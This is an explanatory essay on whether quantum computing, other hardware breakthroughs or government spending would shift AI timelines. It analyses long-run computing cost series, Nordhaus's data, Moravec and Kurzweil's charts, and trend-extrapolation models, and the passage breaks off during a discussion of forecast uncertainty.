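# Quantum computing, other hardware breakthroughs and government spending: would they change AI timelines?

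## The question and the quantities it turns on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution over years. Today's AI systems learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers against huge quantities of data, and so far more arithmetic in training has generally produced more capable systems. Many timelines are therefore based partly on projections of how much computing power developers will be able to afford.

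The approach is decades old. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each put the date in the late 2020s. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from tests of what AI systems can do, but computing power is still one of its model's inputs.

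If hardware matters this much, a new kind of computer or a large government programme might change AI timelines. Some forecasters doubt that either would change the overall trend. Their view has two parts, which need separate names because someone can accept one and reject the other.

### The continuity claim and the fixed-shift claim

The continuity claim is that the long-run growth of computing continues whatever the underlying technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted five computing technologies since the 1890 United States census: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and that a successor takes over as the old one flattens. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and listed three-dimensional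 chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the possible successors.

*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) is a recent restatement of the continuity claim. It describes the growth as "exogenous to the economy", meaning that budgets and business cycles do not set its pace, and recommends planning on another 20 years of it. This claim covers a much longer curve than Moore's law proper, which concerns only chips, the latest stretch of that curve. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years.

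The claim appeals to forecasters because, if it holds, they don't need to guess which technology will replace the silicon chip. A breakthrough in quantum computing would also be no reason to change a predicted date, because the extrapolated curve already includes breakthroughs of that sort. Forecasts based on the curve would be too late if a new machine exceeded the curve, and too early if no successor to the silicon chip arrived in time.

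The fixed-shift claim is that extra government investment would bring every later AI milestone forward by the same number of years without changing the growth rate. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates the size of the shift for a United States project that spends about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak, and pools the private sector's chips. By the end of 2027, it estimates, such a project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, roughly two years ahead of schedule. Pooling the existing chips alone would gain about a year. These estimates cover only the head start, and don't test the further claim that growth then resumes at its old pace.

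A forecaster who accepts this can subtract the same amount of time from every forecast date. But if public money raises the growth rate, a correction that is right for near milestones will be too small for distant ones.

If hardware growth is exogenous, public money can only buy more of whatever hardware exists, and the fixed-shift claim follows easily. In Kurzweil's equations, however, knowledge of how to build computers accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by the money spent on it, and growth speeds up because spending rises. Believing that hardware follows one long curve therefore does not settle how governments could affect it.

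### Exponential growth and logarithmic charts

Suppose a dollar buys one million operations per second today, and the figure doubles every two years. It buys two million after two years, four million after four, 32 million after ten and 1,024 million after twenty. This is exponential growth: the quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time. If the yearly factor is *g*, then

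value after *t* years = starting value × *g*^*t*

and the doubling time is log 2 ÷ log *g*. In the example *g* is about 1.41, or 41% a year.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Twenty years of this growth is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. That is almost exactly three orders of magnitude, or one about every 6.6 years.

On an ordinary chart, the first decade of the example would look flat and the last few years would look steep. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and the slope of the line shows the growth rate. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* reports that computation per dollar improved by 21 orders of magnitude, which is about 70 doublings in 128 years, or one every 22 months on average.

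An average growth rate can obscure acceleration, however. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic chart and got a line that curved upward. He estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is superexponential. The continuity claim therefore has a modest version, in which growth continues at a roughly steady rate, and a bolder one, in which it keeps accelerating.

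### Effective compute

Three things determine how far a developer's training effort goes: how much computing a dollar buys, how many dollars the developer spends, and how well the methods use the computing. They multiply:

effective compute = price-performance × spending × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, and it equals price-performance multiplied by spending. The number of operations also depends on how long the training run lasts, but spending accounts for this because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen since a base year.

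Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early calculation of this kind at OpenAI. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the amount of arithmetic that 2012 methods, scaled up with no new ideas, would have needed to match the systems of 2018. They considered this estimate the most speculative part of their paper because it used one image-recognition task to represent the whole field.

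Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same structure as a chain. Price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Together, improvements in the two cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

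Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so growth rates add as well:

growth of log(effective compute) = growth of log(price-performance) + growth of log(spending) + growth of log(algorithmic efficiency)

Hernandez and Brown's example adds 5.5 orders of magnitude from compute and 1.4 from algorithms, for a total of 6.9. As a purely illustrative yearly example, if price-performance grows 1.4-fold, spending 2.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.15 + 0.38 + 0.48, or about one, and price-performance contributes the least.

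The table applies some invented events to that invented baseline.

| Event | Factor that changes | Effective compute relative to no event, after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new machine offers ten times the computing per dollar, once | Price-performance | 10× | 10× |
| A government doubles the budget of the largest training run and keeps it doubled | Spending | 2× | 2× |
| Publicly funded chip research lifts yearly price-performance growth from 1.4× to 1.7× | Price-performance | 1.2× | 7× |
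| Publicly funded research lifts yearly algorithmic growth from 3× to 4× | Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 18× |

New hardware would improve price-performance, but the full tenfold gain appears only if the hardware can do all of the training arithmetic. Quantum computers are harder to classify because they promise to run different algorithms with fewer steps, so part of any gain would count as algorithmic efficiency. Governments can raise spending immediately by buying chips, or they can fund research to improve price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, which is slower and less certain.

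The factors are also less independent than the formula suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better algorithm as a function of the amount of compute, where earlier work had often used a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, quotes one of the paper's comparisons in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A developer who buys more compute then also gets extra algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that forecasting models can treat compute and algorithms as interchangeable only if algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. The experiments behind the comparison were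 small, and Epoch AI cautions against extending them by five orders of magnitude to the size of real models. Even so, the formula is safest when used only for accounting, because it is a poor guide to cause and effect.

### Three different trends

In this debate, "the trend" may mean the price of computing, the size of the largest training runs, or what AI systems can do. These have changed at very different rates.

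Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the operations per dollar of graphics chips used in AI. Epoch AI has a newer estimate for the AI chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025, with operations per dollar growing about 49% a year, or doubling every 21 months.

Training compute has grown much faster. According to Our World in Data, the compute behind notable AI systems grew 1.5-fold a year from 1950 to 2010 and 4.6-fold a year from 2010 to 2025. Most of the recent growth came from spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and it cites an estimate that training runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these by the 49% gain in price-performance gives about fourfold a year, not far from the measured 4.6-fold, though the periods do not quite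 match. On those figures, cheaper computing supplied less than a third of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If budgets stopped rising, a forecaster who correctly predicted computing per dollar could still be badly wrong about training compute.

AI ability is harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, a direct score such as error in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the problems a system can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt at a common measure, combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. The trend in hardware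 prices showed no comparable change in 2024. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. Kurzweil had already called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines in 2001.

A steady trend in one of these quantities is therefore weak evidence about the others. Even measures of hardware have followed different trends. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while computations per dollar continued to climb.

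### One-off gains and growth-rate changes

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a one-off tenfold improvement puts it one year ahead of its old path. If growth then continues at the same rate, it stays one year ahead, so every later milestone arrives exactly one year early. On a logarithmic chart, the new growth line runs parallel to the old one, one order of magnitude higher.

The second line shows a change in the growth rate. It starts from the same point as the baseline, with no jump, but climbs one and a half orders of magnitude a year instead of one. A milestone three orders of magnitude up arrives after two years instead of three, a gain of one year. For a milestone twelve orders of magnitude up, the wait falls from twelve years to eight, so the gain grows to four years.

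The fixed-shift claim is that government money produces the parallel line. This requires the extra money to last and the baseline to be straight. If a government doubles a budget for three years and then withdraws, spending drops back to the old line. Kurzweil models recessions, including the Great Depression, in a similar way in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats them as weak cycles after which the economy "snaps back" to its exponential path. The baseline matters because a tenfold gain on a superexponential curve is worth fewer years the later it comes, so a shift of a constant number of years cannot be exactly right if the bolder version of the continuity claim is true.

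Growth rates can also fall, and the effect on dates is just as disproportionate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. It assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute proportionally slows growth in task length. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time are delayed by seven years.

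Real data seldom show either pattern cleanly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places it in April 2024 on the Capabilities Index and in October 2024 on a measure of task length. In the first year or so after a break, a jump and a steeper slope can fit the few available points about equally well, although they imply very different dates for distant milestones.

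## The cost of computing since 1850

The continuity claim rests on charts of how much computing a dollar has bought since the nineteenth century. Nobody kept such a record at the time, so economists and engineers have reconstructed it from technical manuals, price lists and old speed trials. Their estimates broadly agree for the period since 1945 but differ greatly for the decades before it. Forecasters need those earlier figures to judge what happened to the trend when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

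### How Nordhaus built his series

The best-documented series on the cost of computing comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus assigns a computer power of one to a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds, and he rates every machine as a multiple of that.

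No single task can measure computing performance across the whole period. An adding machine of 1905 could not play chess, and timing additions alone would miss most of what a computer of 2005 did. Nordhaus therefore used different measures for different periods and joined them together. Up to about 1944, he relied mainly on addition time. For machines from the Second World War until the early 1970s, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, an American research institute. For later machines, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs timed on each computer.

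Knight's data, a valuable source on early computers, cover 225 machines available between 1944 and 1963 and 63 more from 1963 to 1967, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). For each, Knight gave the seconds of rental time that a dollar bought and the operations per second, which he estimated from about 30 characteristics of the machine.

Nordhaus also used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which can rate both early calculators and early computers:

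computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. The first bracket approximates the information in each operation, and the second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Nordhaus linked the measures in a chain. If machine B is 20 times as fast as machine A on an old test, and machine C is 50 times as fast as B on a newer test, then C is rated 1,000 times as fast as A, although A and C never ran the same task. Errors at the links could build up over a trillionfold range, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Those timings put the Dell at 470 billion times hand speed, compared with 410 billion on the chained index, so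 the index is roughly right, at least for plain arithmetic.

To get from speed to cost, Nordhaus turned each machine's purchase price into a yearly charge, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He then added operating costs and corrected for inflation.

### The fall in cost and the break of 1944

On this measure, a million units of computer power cost about $500 by hand in 1850 and about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006, both in 2006 dollars. The cost fell roughly seven-trillionfold, or nearly 13 orders of magnitude. Relative to wages, which rose over the same period, the fall was about ten times larger.

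Almost all of the fall in the cost of computing came after the Second World War. Nordhaus puts the gains before the 1940s at around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. To measure the later fall, he fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The slope was −0.006 before 1945, −0.451 from 1945 to 1955, and −0.425 from 1955 to 1965.

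These are logarithmic rates. A slope of −0.451 means that cost is multiplied by e^(−0.451), or 0.64, each year, a fall of 36%. The table gives Nordhaus's rates and their equivalents in more familiar terms.

| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Ordinary fall per year | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 36% | 1.5 years |
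| 1955–65 | 43% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 46% | 1.1 years |

The pre-war slope has a standard error of 0.010, which is larger than the slope, so the regression is consistent with either a slow fall or no fall. The 3% figure comes from a cruder method, comparing typical machines of different periods. Of the six changes in slope, only those in 1945 and 1985 differ clearly from zero. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, and Nordhaus could not determine its timing or cause.

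He chose the dates of those bends himself, but he also used a Chow test to estimate the date of the main break from the data. The test checks whether separate lines before and after a given year fit better than one line throughout. The best-fitting year was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the change at 1940 and found strong evidence for it, with a t-statistic of 27.7, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.

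The post-war rates also depend on how they are measured. When Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over the same 11 months, one showed improvement of 38% a year and the other 24%. After 1969, the United States government's price index for computers fell less than half as fast as his own. The official index tracks the prices of components, while his tracks the price of completing a task. A gap of ten percentage points between two decades therefore means little, but the gap between 22% and 74% is much harder to explain by the choice of benchmark.

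Other researchers have found similar long-run averages. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several series and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s. Arithmetic on numbers with decimal points, which is closer to what AI training needs, had improved more slowly, by a factor of ten every 7.7 years.

### What the popular charts plot

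Forecasters more often cite the charts by Moravec and Kurzweil. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 by how many million instructions per second $1,000 worth of computer could run. It reports a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and a still faster pace afterwards. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* puts the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

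Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines, which he chose for being famous, has nearly the same vertical axis: calculations per second per $1,000. It is a poor independent check on Moravec, because its source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data file and one of his books. Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data, which he printed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

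S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00]

Here S is calculations per second per $1,000. The year is in the exponent of an exponent, so growth is superexponential. The formula gives 10⁻⁵ for 1900 and about 10^9.4 for 2000. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil described the record as "a smooth progression for 110 years".

Nordhaus's figures match the size of the total gain but don't show smooth growth. Kurzweil's formula requires the growth rate to rise every year. In logarithmic terms, it implies a gain of about 31% a year in 1950 and 45% in 1980. Nordhaus measured 45% a year in the decade after 1945, followed by a long slowdown to 22% around 1980. The formula also implies that computing per dollar was more than doubling every year by 2023, well above Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for recent AI chips.

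The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date. His 2023 version, on steve.blog, plots computation per constant dollar across 19 orders of magnitude and adds recent graphics processors and AI chips. It shows only the best machine of each period, omitting thousands that offered worse value. This affects the slope, because a record can only rise. If early machines varied widely in value for money, the record would tend to improve as inventors built more of them, even if the typical machine got no better. Nordhaus found such a spread among the early devices, and it had nearly vanished by the 1990s.

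The earliest points also need care. A reader commented under Jurvetson's chart that it places the Analytical Engine at about 1898. Charles Babbage designed the machine in the 1830s, and nobody built it in his lifetime.

### The dispute over 1900 to 1940

Moravec's thousandfold pre-war gain is far larger than anything in Nordhaus's data. Nordhaus found that the best pre-war machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation, and that the median device of 1900–39 was about 18 times as fast. Kurzweil's formula implies an even larger gain than Moravec's, about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, which draws largely on Moravec, shows a gain of about 250-fold over 48 years. AI Impacts calls growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small".

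One reason for the disagreement is that the authors count different things as cost. Moravec and Kurzweil divide speed by the price of the machine. Nordhaus adds operating costs, which for a desk calculator are mostly the wage of the person pressing the keys. In the 2002 appendix, which lists data for each machine, the Victor Model 110 of 1919 added at the same speed as the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 and cost about an eighth as much after inflation. By purchase price, that is an eightfold gain in 14 years. Yet Nordhaus gives the Victor a total cost per calculation about 50% higher than that of the Burroughs. The machine itself made up only 2% of that cost, so its lower price made little difference, and a different formula gave it a lower speed rating.

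Single-purpose machines can also distort the trend. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census read 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours during a government test, far faster than any other method of counting people by category. It could not subtract, multiply or divide. On Nordhaus's scale, which rates general arithmetic, it cost half as much per calculation as a clerk and more than twice as much as an Odhner calculator of 1874. A curve that begins with the census machine therefore starts low and looks steeper.

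Many of the individual ratings are also unreliable. Nordhaus found Moravec's data poorly documented and in places inaccurate, but he still had to use Moravec's ratings for six of the 19 machines up to 1939 in his 2002 appendix. Two of those six are rated slower than a clerk with a pencil. With ratings like these, the choice of first and last machine can determine whether speed per dollar appears to rise or fall. Using Moravec's ratings, speed per dollar of purchase price rises about 1,200-fold from the Torres arithmometer of 1920 to Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, but falls 25-fold from the Monroe calculator of 1911 to Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939.

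Nordhaus warns of large errors in his figures for the entire period before 1945. He considers the data reasonably reliable for 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies in his 2007 paper. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and he had to assume that most of these machines multiplied by repeated addition.

For ordinary office arithmetic, though, his low figure is easier to believe than Moravec's. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which had an incentive to exaggerate, reported that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the United States Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for the calculator operator, and won four of the five contests. Both results are hard to reconcile with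 a thousandfold advantage for machines by 1940.

Moravec and Nordhaus still agree that computing improved faster once electronic machines arrived. Moravec's figures show a thousandfold gain in 40 years, a logarithmic rate of 17% a year, and then a millionfold gain in the next 40 years, a rate of 35%. The rate therefore doubled on his figures, and it rose at least fifteenfold on Nordhaus's.

### Extending the pre-war trend

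A forecaster in 1939 who believed that the cost of computing followed a single long-run trend could have extended that trend to the early 2000s. Nordhaus's medians for each period show how accurate that forecast would have been.

1. The median cost for 1900–39 is $91.60 per million units of computer power, in 2006 dollars.
2. From the late nineteenth century to that period, cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 1.1% a year.
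3. From about 1920, the middle of the period, to 2003 is 83 years. The forecast is therefore $91.60 × e^(−0.011 × 83) = $91.60 × 0.40, or about $37.
4. The median cost for 2000–06 was $1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰.
5. Dividing the forecast by the actual cost gives 2.7 × 10¹¹.

A forecast based on the pre-war trend overestimates the cost of computing by 11.4 orders of magnitude. At the pre-war rate, the fall in cost that took about 80 years would have taken about 2,500 years.

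Different estimates from the early data change the size of the error but do not remove it. With Nordhaus's rounder figure of 3% a year, the forecast for 2003 is $7.60, which is still 10.7 orders of magnitude too high. The most favourable assumption, Moravec's thousandfold gain in 40 years, gives a forecast of about $0.00006 from the same starting cost, which is 400,000 times too high.

A forecaster who started after the war would have done far better. Nordhaus's median cost for the 1940s is $25.70, and his rate for 1945–55 is 45.1% a year. Extending that rate for 58 years from 1945 gives $1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 2003, and the actual figure was $1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰. The match is this close partly by luck, because the decades of slow and fast progress happened to average out. The standard error on the 1945 bend is 0.065, which compounds over 58 years to a factor of about 40 in either direction. But even a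 fortyfold miss would be only 1.6 orders of magnitude, over a period in which the industry moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips.

### Which changes of technology changed the slope

The machine list in Nordhaus's 2002 appendix helps locate the break more precisely. Electromechanical calculators, which used electricity to drive or trigger moving parts, improved on purely mechanical ones by a factor of about ten. This was a one-off gain, with little sign of faster growth afterwards.

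Relay machines switched using metal contacts that an electric current opened and closed. They were flexible, but the Harvard Mark I of 1944 cost about as much per calculation as a clerk, and Bell Labs' Model V of 1947 cost slightly more. ENIAC, funded by the United States Army, entered service in 1946. It used vacuum tubes, which switch without moving parts, and cost about 1/290 as much per calculation as the Model V. Within three years EDSAC, a vacuum-tube machine at Cambridge, had cut the cost by another factor of five.

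The switch from relays to vacuum tubes cut the cost of computing by about two and a half orders of magnitude, and the cost then kept falling by roughly a third every year. We cannot tell from the record how much of this fall came from the tube itself, because stored programs, better software and wartime funding arrived in the same few years.

Later changes of technology affected the cost of computing much less. For years, tube and transistor computers had similar costs per calculation. In 1957 the ETL Mark IV, a Japanese transistor computer, cost slightly more per calculation than Zuse's tube-based Z22. In 1961 the American army's BRLESC, which still relied mainly on tubes, was cheaper per calculation than Zuse's transistorised Z23. The microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, also made little difference at first. The Apple II of 1977 sold for $1,300 and the Cray-1 supercomputer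 of 1976 for $10 million, but their costs per calculation differed by only about a third.

The regression results are similar. They show no detectable change in slope in 1955, when transistors were beginning to replace tubes. The slope then flattened in the decade after 1975, as microprocessors spread, and steepened sharply after 1985, when the microprocessor was 14 years old. The fastest progress in the record therefore came from improving an existing technology. Nordhaus notes that the architecture was largely unchanged during this period, with Intel processors descended from the company's first one in 1971.

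Only the change from mechanical to electronic machines clearly changed the long-run slope. After the moves from tubes to transistors and from transistors to chips, the slope stayed within its usual variation from decade to decade. Both moves replaced one kind of electronic switch with another inside the same stored-program design. A forecaster who expects the next technology to stay on the curve is assuming that it will be a similar replacement, and only two such replacements are on record.

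## Whether a trend carries over to new kinds of machine

A forecaster who extends a trend past the end of one technology needs some reason to think the next technology will roughly continue it. Writers on the subject mostly cite how technologies replace one another, steady demand and industry planning, or the experience producers build up. These explanations all fit the past reasonably well, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen when silicon chips stop improving.

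### Explanations for a long, steady trend

Kurzweil explains the trend as a chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes off as progress in the old one flattens. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, similarly describes decades of roughly exponential growth in chips and disk drives as many S-curves added together.

The average growth rate of such a chain depends on how much each technology improves before it flattens and how long its successor takes to arrive. Suppose each technology improves computing per dollar 1,000-fold before it flattens, and a successor takes over every 20 years. Growth then averages 41% a year. If the next successor takes 30 years to arrive, the average for that stretch drops to 26%. The S-shape doesn't determine the size of the gain or the length of the wait, so the argument gives good reason to expect the old technology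 to flatten but much weaker reason to expect its replacement on time. Kurzweil's accelerating version also requires the gains to get larger or the waits shorter with each change.

S-curves work better for a technology that is already spreading, because a computer that nobody sells yet has no adoption data to fit a curve to. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a method with known accuracy for forecasting any technology that follows an S-curve. Even with decades of data on solar power, the method's 90% range for the world's yearly solar generation in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

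The demand-and-planning explanation is that buyers always want cheaper computing and the industry organises itself to supply it. Chip companies used Moore's law to schedule their own research, which made the prediction partly self-fulfilling. If one technology stops improving, we should expect companies to move their research money to whatever else buyers will pay for. That makes a successor more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and the industry's plans have failed before. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that Kurzweil took his projection of processor clock speeds for 2001 to 2016 from the industry's 2002 roadmap, and actual speeds fell well short of it. Staying on schedule also gets more expensive. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years.

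The explanation from experience goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in 1936. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant fraction every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, *w* is about 0.32. Cost then falls 12% a year when cumulative production grows 50% a year, but only 3% a year when that growth slows to 10%.

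Wright's law gives different predictions for a new kind of machine depending on whether earlier machines are included in the count of units built. If the new machine uses the old one's factories and skills, the old count continues. If it shares nothing with its predecessor, the count starts near zero and doublings come quickly. A company that has built 100 machines reaches about 100,000 after ten doublings, and if cost falls 20% per doubling, it falls ninefold over that period. That is fast progress, but a machine that started out a thousand times too expensive would still be over a hundred times too expensive.

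Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that Wright's law is useful for policy only if production causes cost to fall. If it does, a government that buys more machines makes them cheaper sooner, but if cost depends only on the date, its purchases make no difference. The causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when its price falls. The paper also cites research showing that some technologies improved substantially before anyone had much experience of producing them.

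### Straight lines and accelerating curves

The simplest statistical model of the trend is the exponential. If *y* is computing per dollar and *t* is the year, then

log *y* = α + β*t* + noise

which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested it on six measures covering data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, with and without cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They used only record-setting machines, those that beat everything before them.

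Their main alternative was a curve that can bend:

*y* = [1 + λ(α + β*t*)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when the formula gives infinite performance. The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures. No machine can be infinitely fast, so growth must stop following the formula before the date when it gives infinite performance. The estimates of that date were too uncertain to be useful.

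They also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential, log *y* = ζ + e^(η + θ*t*), which accelerates without ever becoming infinite, and a pair of straight lines with different slopes, joined at whatever date fitted best. The paired lines also beat the single straight line on all six measures. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the paired lines did better than the bending curve on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did worse than the bending curve on four. But the differences were small, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which shape was best.

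The shape matters a lot for a forecast because the paired lines imply that growth is steady now, while both curves imply that it will keep accelerating. A single break in the 1940s, like the one Nordhaus found, would be enough to make an accelerating curve fit the whole period better than one straight line. Rejecting the straight line is therefore poor evidence that growth is still accelerating. The comparison also tested each formula only on the data used to fit it, and formulas that agree closely over a century of data can diverge widely a few decades later.

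### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different approach and tested it on data that the forecasts had not used. They model the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + μ + *n*

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The term *n* is a random shock whose typical size is *K*.

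A random walk resembles the straight-line model, except that surprises have permanent effects. After a year of unusually fast progress, the next year starts from the new level, whereas in the straight-line model cost later returns to the line.

The view that hardware breakthroughs are already "in the curve" depends on the straight-line model. If cost instead follows a random walk, a machine that unexpectedly cuts the cost of computing tenfold makes computing a tenth as expensive in every later year as it would otherwise have been. This is the one-off gain described earlier, where the new trend line runs parallel to the old one. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons, although most of their data series were too short for a direct statistical test between the two models.

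The random walk also yields a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes,

expected squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from misjudging the drift. It grows with the square of the horizon because even a small error in the drift makes the forecast more wrong each year, and it shrinks as the forecaster collects more years of data.

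Farmer and Lafond gathered cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and checking them against what happened. Each of their 6,391 forecasts used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected until Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

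They estimate a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24 for transistors, based on 38 years of data. Putting these values into the version of the formula that allows for runs gives the following forecasts.

| Years ahead | Expected gain in transistors per dollar | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7- to 55-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 15- to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590- to 820,000-fold |

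The ranges are wide, but ten years ahead they amount to only about four and a half years of normal progress in either direction. DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, was more erratic, with a drift of −0.45 and a *K* of 0.38, which gives a ten-year range of roughly 2-fold to 3,500-fold.

There are two reasons to think these ranges are too narrow for a change of technology. The first is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known to exclude them. One of the 13 was nuclear power, which got more expensive.

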